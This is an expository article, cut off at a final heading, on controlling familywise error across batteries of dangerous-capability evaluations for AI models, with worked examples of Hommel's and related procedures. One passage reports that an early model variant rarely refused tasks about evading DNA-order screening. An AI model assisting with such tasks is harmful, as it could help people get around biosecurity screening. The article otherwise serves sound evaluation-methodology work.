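# Controlling Error Across a Battery of Dangerous-Capability Tests: Hommel's Procedure, Lost Power, and Whether a Pass on Every Test Can Be Certified

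## What a battery of dangerous-capability tests is, and what a pass can mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do mass harm. The main areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research, which could speed up the development of even more capable models. A dangerous-capability evaluation gives the model a set of tasks from one of these areas and scores its output. A *battery* is the set of evaluations that a developer runs on one model for one decision, and today it may include about twenty evaluations.

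Each evaluation samples a few dozen or a few hundred of the countless tasks that a real user could set, so the model's score depends partly on luck. An evaluation can indicate a danger that does not exist or miss one that does, and the more evaluations a battery has, the more likely it is that at least one of them errs. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the middle of the twentieth century and have procedures that cap the chance of any false result in a family of tests. Hommel's procedure, from 1988, is one of the more powerful. The value of such a cap here depends on the hypothesis each test is designed to reject, because a "pass" can mean either that the test did not find danger or that it found evidence that the model falls short of dangerous capability.

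### The batteries of 2026

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a new model and what safeguards it applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers 19 scored evaluations in three domains: eight in biology and chemistry, six in cybersecurity and five in AI self-improvement. It includes two older biology tests that OpenAI will then retire. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tying safeguards to capabilities, a model can reach a High or a Critical level in each domain. In biology, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering without human intervention.

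OpenAI gives each of the eight current biology evaluations a number that it calls an indicative threshold.

| Evaluation | Level | Size | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
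| TroubleshootingBench | High | 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Packaging of viral shells (AAV capsids) | Critical | 1,100 held-out sequences | rank correlation 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Function of the protein SHP2 | Critical | 411 mutations, about half held out | mean R² 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | data on 3 viruses and 35 receptor proteins | composite score 0.75 | 0.45 |
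| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Critical | 30 days of sequencing | prediction loss 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The percentages in parentheses count every refusal as a success. OpenAI trains its models to decline many dual-use questions, so a raw score can understate what the model knows, and the adjusted score is a deliberate upper bound. Counting refusals this way can determine whether a score reaches the threshold. On the tacit-knowledge set, the raw score of 63.33 percent is 38 right answers out of 60, well short of the 48 the threshold requires, but adding the 16 refusals and partial refusals raises the count to 54. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplies the virology questions, tested a pre-release version of the model and excluded refused questions, which gave 57.8 percent. Much the same test therefore has three defensible scores, even before accounting for sampling error.

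The thresholds are estimates too. For three of the four High-level tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from a group of human experts. The groups were 36 virologists for the virology set, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA, and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different 12 might well have produced a different threshold. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest Critical-level tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult.

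The cybersecurity tests vary widely in size. ExploitGym has 869 software vulnerabilities that the model must turn into working attacks, SRE-Bench has 262 compiled programs to reverse-engineer, SEC-bench Pro has 183 vulnerabilities to find, ExploitBench has 41 to exploit, and an internal test on software like OpenAI's own has 22 targets. A sixth evaluation extends ExploitBench to flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The Critical threshold is defined in words, not as a score. Among other things, a model meets it by developing working attacks, without human help, on many hardened real-world systems through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI judged that Astra meets it, partly because the model broke into a widely used browser on its own in a supervised trial. Such a demonstration needs hardly any statistics, but sampling matters more when a model has not shown the ability and the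 developer wants to say that it lacks it.

AI self-improvement was the domain where Astra stayed below the High level. Its battery includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, 72 machine-learning competitions, 12 exercises in improving a small model, and tests of low-level code and small-scale training. Astra fixed 78.05 percent of the bugs. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but does not state the threshold in the text.

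Programs do some of the grading. They can check a multiple-choice answer, compare a prediction with a laboratory measurement, or confirm that the model has retrieved a secret string from a machine it was supposed to break into. OpenAI uses AI models for other judgments. An AI judge decides whether the attack in ExploitGym used the intended flaw, and an AI judge gives zero to attempts that cheat in the exercises on improving a small model. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it had another AI agent redo that part. The grader therefore has its own error rate, which several evaluations may share.

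In the written results for all three domains, OpenAI reports scores without confidence intervals and mentions no correction for the number of tests. It does report 95 percent confidence intervals elsewhere in the same card, in its table of attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers.

The newest cards have the same general structure. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", which makes it less obvious which tests to count as the battery. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of several exploratory biology tests. One is built on only 21 unpublished experimental results, and another, a simulated laboratory, has no indicative threshold yet. The count of tests that might err should include such a test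 only when its result can affect the decision.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cybersecurity. Its five cyber capability evaluations include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses, and its biology tests include a version of the viral-shell task. Anthropic defines its biological thresholds in words. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds this "difficult to say with full confidence", and judges that the model does not reach CB-2. It reaches the same two conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus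 5.5. Someone must translate a verbal threshold into a score before it can be used in a statistical test, and much of the disagreement about whether a model is dangerous may be about that translation.

The version of a model that the developer tests also matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models, released in November, are a single underlying model with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused tasks about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such task. A low score from the later variant would reveal little about what the model can do.

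The leading models have already crossed some thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. An *all-pass certificate* is a claim, with a stated error probability, that a model is below the threshold in every domain. Given OpenAI's finding, nobody could issue one for GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level. Whether one could be issued is still an open question for weaker models, and for thresholds that developers believe their best models have not reached, such as Critical in biology or CB-2.

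### One test, then ten

Suppose that a model would succeed on some fixed share of all the tasks of a certain kind. Nobody knows this true success rate. The developer counts the model as dangerous in the domain if the rate is at or above a *capability threshold*, written p0, and tries to learn about it by running a limited number of tasks and counting the successes. (Several of the biology scores in the table are correlations or losses instead of success rates. The arithmetic for those is different, but the logic is the same.)

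A *null hypothesis* is the claim about the true rate that the tester keeps unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed, so a smaller p-value means the data are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the null hypothesis covers a range of rates, the tester uses the rate in that range that gives the largest p-value, which is p0 in the tests below. The tester also chooses a level, *alpha*, in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger than alpha. With alpha at 0.05, the tester will reject a true null hypothesis, a mistake called a *false positive*, at most 5 percent of the time. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis. It rises with the number of tasks and with the distance between the true rate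 and p0.

Now take ten tests at alpha = 0.05 and suppose that all ten null hypotheses are true. If the tests are independent, the probability that none of them gives a false positive is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.599. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401.

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among the tests in a battery. The GPT-6 Astra battery has 19 scored evaluations. If they were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the familywise error rate would be 62 percent.

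That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the tests are independent. If the ten tests always err together, the familywise error rate is 5 percent, the same as for a single test. If their false positives never coincide, the separate chances add up to 50 percent, the maximum for ten tests at this level. Two batteries of the same size can therefore need very different amounts of correction, and the list of tests in a system card is not enough to determine how much each one needs.

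### Alarm and clearance

The tester still has to choose which claim is the null hypothesis. In an *alarm test*, the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold. The tester presumes the model safe, and rejecting the null hypothesis raises an alarm. A false positive is a *false alarm*, which leads to a delay or safeguards that the model did not need. In a *clearance test*, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold. The tester presumes the model dangerous, and rejecting the null hypothesis clears the domain. A false positive is a *false clearance*, which means the developer has declared a dangerous model safe in that domain.

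The same data can look quite different in the two tests. Let the threshold be 5 percent, and let the model fail all 50 tasks that it attempts. No result could give less cause for alarm. The p-value of the alarm test is the probability of zero or more successes, which is 1. For the clearance test, the p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would fail 50 times in a row:

0.95^50 = 0.077.

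That is above 0.05, so the tester cannot clear the domain even though the model failed every task. With 50 tasks and this threshold, no result could clear it. The tester would need at least 59 tasks, with the model failing all of them, since 0.95^59 = 0.048.

The table below sorts every possible number of successes for three sample sizes, with the threshold at 5 percent and alpha at 0.05.

| Tasks | Clears the domain | Neither | Raises an alarm |
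|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no result | 0 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 59 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 200 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

A model passes the alarm test with any result short of an alarm, including everything under "Neither", so a pass can be very weak evidence of safety. A model whose true success rate is 10 percent, twice the threshold, reaches the 6 successes in 50 tasks needed for an alarm only 38 percent of the time and passes the other 62 percent. A developer who reads that pass as evidence of safety would clear a dangerous model without breaking any rule of the test. A smaller evaluation makes such a pass even more likely, so a developer who wants to pass has no statistical reason to collect more data.

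The clearance test reverses that incentive, since only more data can clear a model, but it can fail to clear safe models. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the threshold, will succeed at least once in 59 tasks about 45 percent of the time, and with 59 tasks a single success blocks clearance. The tester needs 93 tasks to tolerate one success.

The 40 percent from the previous calculation means something different for each kind of test. If ten independent alarm tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for a model at the edge of safety, a model at that edge in every domain has a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one. With ten clearance tests, a model exactly at the threshold in every domain has a 40 percent chance of being wrongly cleared in at least one. A procedure that limits the familywise error rate limits whichever of these errors the tester has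 defined as a false positive, but not the other.

### Reading a published score both ways

OpenAI's comparison of scores with indicative thresholds shows only which side of the line each score fell on. A model whose true rate is exactly on the line would land on the safe side about half the time, so the comparison is neither an alarm test nor a clearance test. The published figures do allow a rough clearance test for ProtocolQA, the only High-level biology evaluation on which Astra stayed below the threshold. With refusals counted as successes, Astra scored 49 out of 108, against a threshold of 54 percent. If the questions are independent, the clearance p-value is about 0.045, so Astra would narrowly clear this one evaluation at the 0.05 level. An ordinary 95 percent interval for its success rate, however, runs from about 36 to 55 percent, which includes the threshold. The calculation also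 treats the 54 percent as exact, although it comes from 19 people.

The debugging evaluation leaves more room for doubt. A score of 78.05 percent on 41 bugs means the model fixed 32 and failed to fix 9. With that record, a clearance test at the 0.05 level could show that the model is below a threshold only if the threshold were about 88 percent or higher. If OpenAI's unstated threshold were 85 percent, the score would be below it, but the evaluation would not have shown that the model's true success rate is. OpenAI has other evidence and does not base its decision on this score alone. Still, 41 tasks is an ordinary size for an agentic evaluation, since each task must be built by hand and may take hours of computing to run.

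Outside bodies have begun to set out what developers should report. STREAM, a standard for biological and chemical evaluations that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, calls for the number and type of test items, the grading method, the effort made to elicit the model's best performance, the threshold, the human baseline, and some measure of statistical uncertainty. In the same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which deals more with designing and running assessments than with reporting them. The measure of uncertainty in STREAM lets a reader run both tests. If a 90 percent interval with equal tails lies wholly below the threshold, the model clears at the 5 percent level, and if it lies wholly above, the alarm goes off. But the 90 percent coverage applies to each evaluation separately.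 With ten independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 65 percent.

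## The case for controlling false alarms: closed testing and Hommel's procedure

With a fixed number of tasks, a developer can make false alarms rarer only by missing more real dangers, so it has to choose which error to cap. Statisticians usually cap false positives, which in a battery of alarm tests means keeping the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 percent.

### What a false alarm costs

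One reason to control false alarms is that an alarm can halt development or prompt more testing. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. If there are signs that a model may be nearing the threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may request "deep dive" evaluations, which also take time.

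Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a milder case. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels, but its cyber abilities had risen enough for Google to start a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests. The warning took testing and engineering time, although it was not a false alarm in the statistical sense, since Google took the rise to be real.

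Developers sometimes accept such burdens without proof of danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly as a precaution. Someone who wants to cap false alarms need not object to deliberate precautions, only to those triggered by mistake. If each battery has a 40 percent chance of a false alarm, as calculated earlier for ten independent tests, a developer that releases four models at the edge of safety each year has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Limiting the familywise error rate to 5 percent for each battery lowers that chance to 19 percent.

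The correction also makes the remaining alarms harder to dismiss. A company that runs 19 uncorrected tests and sees one alarm can fairly say that so many tests were likely to produce one by chance. It can no longer say that if it corrected for the number of tests in advance. For this reason, even someone who worries mainly about dangerous models may want the correction.

The inflation also appears in simulated AI evaluations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, so any significant difference between two of them is a false positive. Six pairwise tests at the 0.05 level gave at least one false positive in 19.2 percent of 2,000 simulated runs. That is below the 26.5 percent expected of independent tests, because the comparisons share models, but nearly four times the nominal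 5 percent. A Bonferroni correction reduced the false-positive rate to 4.2 percent.

The chance of a false alarm depends on how close the model is to the thresholds. Suppose there are ten independent evaluations of 50 tasks each, with a threshold of 5 percent and an alarm at 6 or more successes. If the model's true success rate is exactly 5 percent in all ten, the chance of at least one false alarm is 32 percent. (Ten tests at exactly the 0.05 level would give 40 percent, but success counts are whole numbers, so these tests cannot hit that level exactly.) The chance falls to about 14 percent at a true rate of 4 percent, and to about half a percent at 2 percent. The case for a correction is therefore strongest for models near the thresholds, since a model far below all of them hardly needs the protection.

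Some batteries also include tests that should raise an alarm. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, but it would still want to know whether an alarm in another domain was false. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes *weak* control of the familywise error rate, which holds only if every null hypothesis is true, from *strong* control, which holds whichever of them are true. A battery needs strong control, which closed testing provides.

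### Closed testing

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel stated the principle of closed testing in 1976. It starts by adding hypotheses about sets of domains to the list. The *joint hypothesis* for a set is that the model is safe, meaning below the threshold, in every domain of the set. With only biology and cybersecurity, there are three joint hypotheses: the model is safe in biology, it is safe in cybersecurity, and it is safe in both. If the tester rejects "safe in both", they can conclude that the model is dangerous in at least one of the two domains, but not which one. Counting each single domain as a set of one, m domains give 2^m − 1 joint hypotheses. Four domains give 15, and 19 evaluations give 524,287.

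For each joint hypothesis, the tester chooses a *local test* that would wrongly reject it with probability at most alpha. Each local test uses the full level alpha, with no adjustment for the others. The closed procedure flags a domain (raises an alarm there) only if the local tests reject every joint hypothesis that includes that domain. To flag biology, the tester must reject "safe in biology", "safe in biology and cybersecurity", and so on up to "safe everywhere".

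This requirement is reasonable. Suppose the biology test alone rejects "safe in biology", but the local test for biology and chemistry together does not reject "safe in both". The tester has not ruled out that the model is safe in both, and therefore safe in biology, so flagging biology would be premature.

The proof that closed testing controls the familywise error rate takes only a few lines. Let T be the set of domains in which the model really is safe. If T is empty, no false alarm is possible. Otherwise the joint hypothesis for T is true, and its local test rejects it with probability at most alpha. Now suppose the procedure raises a false alarm in some domain. Because the alarm is false, that domain belongs to T. The procedure could flag it only after rejecting every joint hypothesis that includes it, and the joint hypothesis for T is one of those. So a false alarm anywhere requires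 the local test for T to err, and

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ P(the local test rejects the joint hypothesis for T) ≤ alpha.

The tester doesn't need to know which domains are in T, because every set has a valid local test. Adding domains does not weaken the guarantee, since any false alarm still requires an error in one test, the local test of T. The proof requires no assumption about how the p-values depend on one another, although a particular local test may need one to be valid.

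A developer loses nothing by considering only closed tests. As Hemerik explains, any procedure with strong control of the familywise error rate either is a closed test or can be replaced by one that flags everything it flags and possibly more. The developer still has to choose the local tests, which are the main difference between the best-known procedures.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg

For a set of s domains, Bonferroni's local test rejects the joint hypothesis if the smallest p-value is at or below alpha/s. If the model is safe in all s domains, each p-value has a probability of at most alpha/s of being that small. The probability that at least one is that small is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most s × alpha/s = alpha. This holds for any dependence between the tests.

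The *Bonferroni procedure* does not test the joint hypotheses. It flags every domain whose p-value is at most alpha/m. For the ten evaluations of 50 tasks, this lowers the level of each test from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the alarm threshold from 6 successes to 8. For a model at the edge in all ten, the chance of a false alarm falls from 32 percent to 3 percent.

Closed testing with Bonferroni local tests can flag more than that without further assumptions. It flags the same domains as the step-by-step procedure that Holm (1979) introduced in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with alpha/m. If it is small enough, the tester flags that domain and compares the next p-value with alpha/(m − 1), then the next with alpha/(m − 2), and stops at the first one that is too large. The threshold rises because each correct flag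 leaves one fewer domain where a false alarm could occur.

Holm's procedure flags everything Bonferroni's does, so the main reasons to use Bonferroni are its simplicity and its simultaneous confidence intervals. Some of the hostility to corrections in general may be hostility to Bonferroni. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) points to critics who equate correction with Bonferroni, and describes Bonferroni as the simplest method but often an inefficient one.

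Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, kept Holm's thresholds but applied them in reverse order. The tester compares the largest p-value with alpha, the next largest with alpha/2, the next with alpha/3, and so on. At the first p-value that meets its threshold, the tester stops and flags that domain and all the remaining domains. Suppose that alpha is 0.05 and four domains all have an alarm p-value of 0.04. Holm's procedure compares the first with 0.0125 and stops without flagging anything, while Hochberg's compares the first with 0.05 and flags all four.

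### The Simes test and Hommel's rule

Four p-values of 0.04 are more suspicious together than any one of them alone, but a test that uses only the smallest ignores this. Simes (1986), in *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, proposed a test that uses all the p-values in a set. It sorts the s p-values and rejects the joint hypothesis if, for at least one k from 1 to s, the k-th smallest is at or below k × alpha/s. With k = 1 this is Bonferroni's condition, so the Simes test rejects whenever Bonferroni's local test does. The Simes test's error rate is exactly alpha for independent tests with continuous p-values, and it stays at or below alpha under some forms of positive dependence.

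The Simes test gives only a verdict on the whole set. It is tempting to go further, find the largest k that meets the condition, and flag the k domains with the smallest p-values. Simes suggested this for exploratory work. Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, showed why it does not control the familywise error rate. Imagine 100 independent tests. In 50 of them the null hypothesis is so obviously false that the p-value is almost zero, and in the other 50 it is true. The smallest p-value among the true null hypotheses then ranks 51st overall, so the tester compares it with 51 × 0.05/100 = 0.0255, when Bonferroni would have used 0.0005. The chance of at least one false positive is 72.5 percent. For a battery of 20 tests with ten obvious dangers, the same calculation gives about 24 percent. (Benjamini and Hochberg later showed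 that this rule does control something else, the expected share of false positives among all rejections.)

Hommel instead used the Simes test as the local test in a closed procedure. Going through every joint hypothesis would be laborious, but he found a rule that gives the same flags:

1. Let h be the largest k for which the j-th smallest of the k largest p-values exceeds j × alpha/k for every j from 1 to k.
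2. Flag every domain whose p-value is at or below alpha/h.
3. If no such k exists, flag every domain.

The k largest p-values belong to the k domains with the least evidence of danger. If the Simes test rejects the joint hypothesis for those domains, it also rejects every other joint hypothesis of the same size, because the p-values in any other set of k domains are no larger at any rank. So h is the size of the largest joint hypothesis that the Simes test fails to reject.

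The closed procedure flags every domain whose p-value is at or below alpha/h, because the Simes test rejects every joint hypothesis that includes such a domain. By the definition of h, the test rejects every joint hypothesis with more than h domains. If a joint hypothesis includes the domain and has s domains, with s no larger than h, its smallest p-value is at or below alpha/h. Since alpha/h is no larger than alpha/s, the test rejects that hypothesis too.

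Conversely, the closed procedure cannot flag a domain whose p-value is above alpha/h. If the domain is among the h domains with the largest p-values, it belongs to a joint hypothesis that the Simes test does not reject. If it is not, it can replace the domain with the smallest p-value in that group. The new smallest p-value still exceeds alpha/h and the others are unchanged, so the Simes test does not reject this joint hypothesis either.

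The instruction to flag everything applies only when every p-value is at or below alpha, as with the four p-values of 0.04. If any p-value exceeds alpha, k = 1 meets the condition, so h exists.

Guo and Rao (2008), in *On Stepwise Control of the Generalized Familywise Error Rate*, interpret h as an estimate of the number of true null hypotheses. Hommel's procedure then amounts to Bonferroni's with h, the estimated number of safe domains, in place of the total number of domains. The estimate is cautious because h is at least the number of truly safe domains whenever the Simes test does not reject the joint hypothesis for those domains, which happens with probability at least 95 percent.

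Each procedure in this table flags everything that the one above it flags, and sometimes more.

| Procedure | Flags a domain if | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | its p-value is at or below alpha/m | none |
| Holm | its p-value and every smaller one meet their thresholds, which for the i-th smallest is alpha/(m − i + 1) | none |
| Hochberg | its p-value or any larger one meets the same threshold | the Simes test must be valid |
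| Hommel | its p-value is at or below alpha/h | the Simes test must be valid |

*A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time* (Meijer, Krebs and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which Hommel's and Hochberg's procedures differ. With p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, Hommel's procedure rejects two hypotheses at the 0.05 level and Hochberg's rejects none. In Hommel's own example of ten p-values, from 0.0021 to 0.0605, Holm's procedure rejects one hypothesis and Hommel's rejects three. The gain can be very small. On a dataset of 4,088 genes that Hemerik analyses, Holm's procedure rejects 53 hypotheses and Hommel's rejects 54.

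Logical connections between hypotheses can reduce the correction further. If Hommel's ten p-values come from comparing five groups in pairs, some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible, and the number of rejections rises from three to five. The correction also shrinks when a developer sets two thresholds on one evaluation, say 30 percent for High and 60 percent for Critical. A model below 30 percent is also below 60 percent, so "below both" is the same hypothesis as "below High". To conclude that the model is Critical, the tester has to reject only "below High" and "below Critical", each at the full 0.05 level, so the second threshold requires no extra correction.

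### Four domains, step by step

Suppose a battery gives one alarm p-value for each of four domains:

- biology: 0.010
- cybersecurity: 0.018
- chemistry: 0.026
- autonomous AI research: 0.300

Without any correction, the tester would flag the first three at the 0.05 level.

Bonferroni's procedure compares every p-value with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so it flags only biology. Holm's procedure also flags biology, then stops because the next p-value, 0.018, is slightly above its threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Hochberg's procedure starts from the largest p-value and works down. The first three p-values are above their thresholds (0.300 against 0.05, 0.026 against 0.025, and 0.018 against 0.0167), so it flags only biology, whose p-value of 0.010 is below 0.0125.

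For Hommel's procedure, the tester first finds h.

| k | The k largest p-values | Values they must exceed | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.026, 0.300 | 0.025, 0.05 | yes |
| 3 | 0.018, 0.026, 0.300 | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | no, 0.026 is too small |
| 4 | 0.010, 0.018, 0.026, 0.300 | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | no, the first three are too small |

The largest k that meets the condition is 2, so h = 2 and the threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025. Hommel's procedure flags biology and cybersecurity.

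The full closed test confirms the flag on cybersecurity. Eight joint hypotheses include that domain, and the Simes test has to reject all of them.

| The model is safe in | p-values | Why the Simes test rejects this |
|---|---|---|
| cybersecurity | 0.018 | 0.018 ≤ 0.05 |
| cybersecurity, biology | 0.010, 0.018 | 0.010 ≤ 0.025 |
| cybersecurity, chemistry | 0.018, 0.026 | 0.018 ≤ 0.025 |
| cybersecurity, AI research | 0.018, 0.300 | 0.018 ≤ 0.025 |
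| cybersecurity, biology, chemistry | 0.010, 0.018, 0.026 | 0.010 ≤ 0.0167 |
| cybersecurity, biology, AI research | 0.010, 0.018, 0.300 | 0.010 ≤ 0.0167 |
| cybersecurity, chemistry, AI research | 0.018, 0.026, 0.300 | 0.026 ≤ 0.0333 |
| all four domains | 0.010, 0.018, 0.026, 0.300 | 0.010 ≤ 0.0125 |

In seven of the eight rows, the smallest p-value is low enough that Bonferroni's local test would also reject the joint hypothesis. The exception is the set of cybersecurity, chemistry and AI research. Its smallest p-value, 0.018, is just above the threshold of 0.0167, and the Simes test rejects only because the next one, 0.026, is below its threshold of 0.0333. The cybersecurity flag therefore depends partly on the suspicious result in chemistry.

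Chemistry gets no flag because the Simes test does not reject the joint hypothesis "safe in chemistry and AI research". The two p-values are 0.026 and 0.300, and the test rejects only if the first is at most 0.025 or the second is at most 0.05.

Software usually reports *adjusted p-values*. A domain's adjusted p-value is the lowest familywise level at which the procedure would flag it. Hommel's procedure gives adjusted p-values of about 0.035 for biology, 0.039 for cybersecurity, 0.052 for chemistry and 0.300 for AI research. Unlike a list of flags, these values show that chemistry only just missed being flagged.

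### An alarm that names no domain

The closed test can also indicate that the model is unsafe in some domain without identifying which one. Suppose the alarm p-values are 0.026 in biology, 0.032 in cybersecurity and 0.90 in chemistry. The Simes test of the joint hypothesis that the model is safe in all three domains compares the sorted p-values with 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. It rejects this hypothesis because the second p-value, 0.032, is below 0.0333.

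Hommel's procedure nevertheless flags none of them. The two largest p-values, 0.032 and 0.90, exceed 0.025 and 0.05 respectively, so h = 2 and the procedure flags only p-values of 0.025 or less. The p-value for biology is 0.026, just above that threshold.

The Simes tests of the joint hypotheses show how both results can hold. The test does not reject "safe in biology and chemistry" or "safe in cybersecurity and chemistry", so the danger might be in cybersecurity alone or in biology alone. But it rejects "safe in biology and cybersecurity", because 0.032 is below 0.05, and it also rejects the only larger set, "safe in all three". Under the closed procedure, we can therefore conclude that the model is at or above the threshold in biology, cybersecurity or both, with the chance of any false statement still capped at 5 percent.

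If the closed test behind Holm's procedure rejects a joint hypothesis, it also flags at least one of the domains in it. Statisticians call this property *consonance*. Closed testing with the Simes test lacks it when there are three or more hypotheses, so it can reject a joint hypothesis without flagging any of the domains in it. This can leave many false null hypotheses unidentified. In Hemerik's gene data, Hommel's procedure identified 54 false null hypotheses, while the closed test it is based on showed that there were at least 104.

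"No domain flagged" is therefore a weaker claim than "the battery raised no alarm". In the three-domain example, the first is true and the second is false. A summary could easily omit this difference, particularly under a policy that ties safeguards to individual domains and has no response to an alarm that doesn't identify one. A system card that used Hommel's procedure would need to report the overall Simes test as well as the flags. In the example, the developer would also know to look next at biology and cybersecurity, since the closed test has narrowed the danger to those two domains.

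### Using the procedure on a battery

Hommel's procedure takes negligible time on 19 evaluations, even with the original algorithm, whose running time grows with the square of the number of tests. That growth matters in genetics, where the older implementation took more than five hours on 500,000 p-values. Meijer and colleagues found an exact method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of tests, and released it in an R package called hommel. For any set of domains, the package can also compute a lower bound on how many are dangerous, which is useful when the procedure raises an alarm but can't identify a specific domain.

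Software for AI evaluation has not yet adopted Hommel's procedure. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers Holm's procedure and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies, including Holm's and Hochberg's but not Hommel's.

*A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014) points out that under Hommel's procedure, a flag in one domain can disappear because of a change in another domain that had no flag. With p-values of 0.022, 0.030 and 0.90, h is 2 and the procedure flags the first domain. If the second p-value rises to 0.035, h becomes 3, the threshold falls to 0.0167, and the flag disappears. This cannot happen with Holm's or Hochberg's procedure. The behavior makes sense because Hommel's procedure pools evidence, but a developer may find it awkward to explain why a biology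 alarm disappeared after a few cybersecurity answers changed.

Choosing which tests to correct for needs more care than choosing a procedure. By default, *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons it runs, even if the user wants to report only some of them. The correction is too weak if it leaves out tests that could have affected the decision, and too strong if it includes irrelevant ones, so a developer that wants fewer alarms has a reason to add irrelevant tests.

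In the four-domain example, Hommel's procedure flagged biology and cybersecurity. If the developer adds an evaluation so hard that the model fails every task, its alarm p-value is 1, h becomes 4, and only biology keeps its flag. With a second such evaluation, h is 6 and the threshold is 0.0083. The procedure then flags nothing, and the Simes test no longer rejects "all domains are safe", even though the results in the original four domains have not changed. Every procedure in this family has some version of this weakness, so the developer has to commit to the list of tests, and the reason for including each one, before it sees any results.

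## The case for lenient correction when a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

A developer can also accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that tests for catastrophic abilities should reverse the usual priorities, because overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm.

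Their advice concerns uplift studies, which compare people who can use an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift ratio is the first group's performance divided by the second's. Researchers should choose the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, for example 5, and recruit enough people for at least 95 percent power to detect it at an alpha of 0.05. At the conventional 80 percent power, the chance of missing an uplift that large is 20 percent, four times the 5 percent chance of a false alarm, while 95 percent power makes the two chances equal.

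Vaccaro and colleagues also want any correction for multiple tests to be lenient, since strict ones such as Bonferroni's "can hide real risks". They ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. They do not accept a non-significant result as evidence of safety and instead require an equivalence test, which, much like a clearance test, presumes that the effect lies outside agreed bounds unless the data show otherwise.

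### Two biology trials

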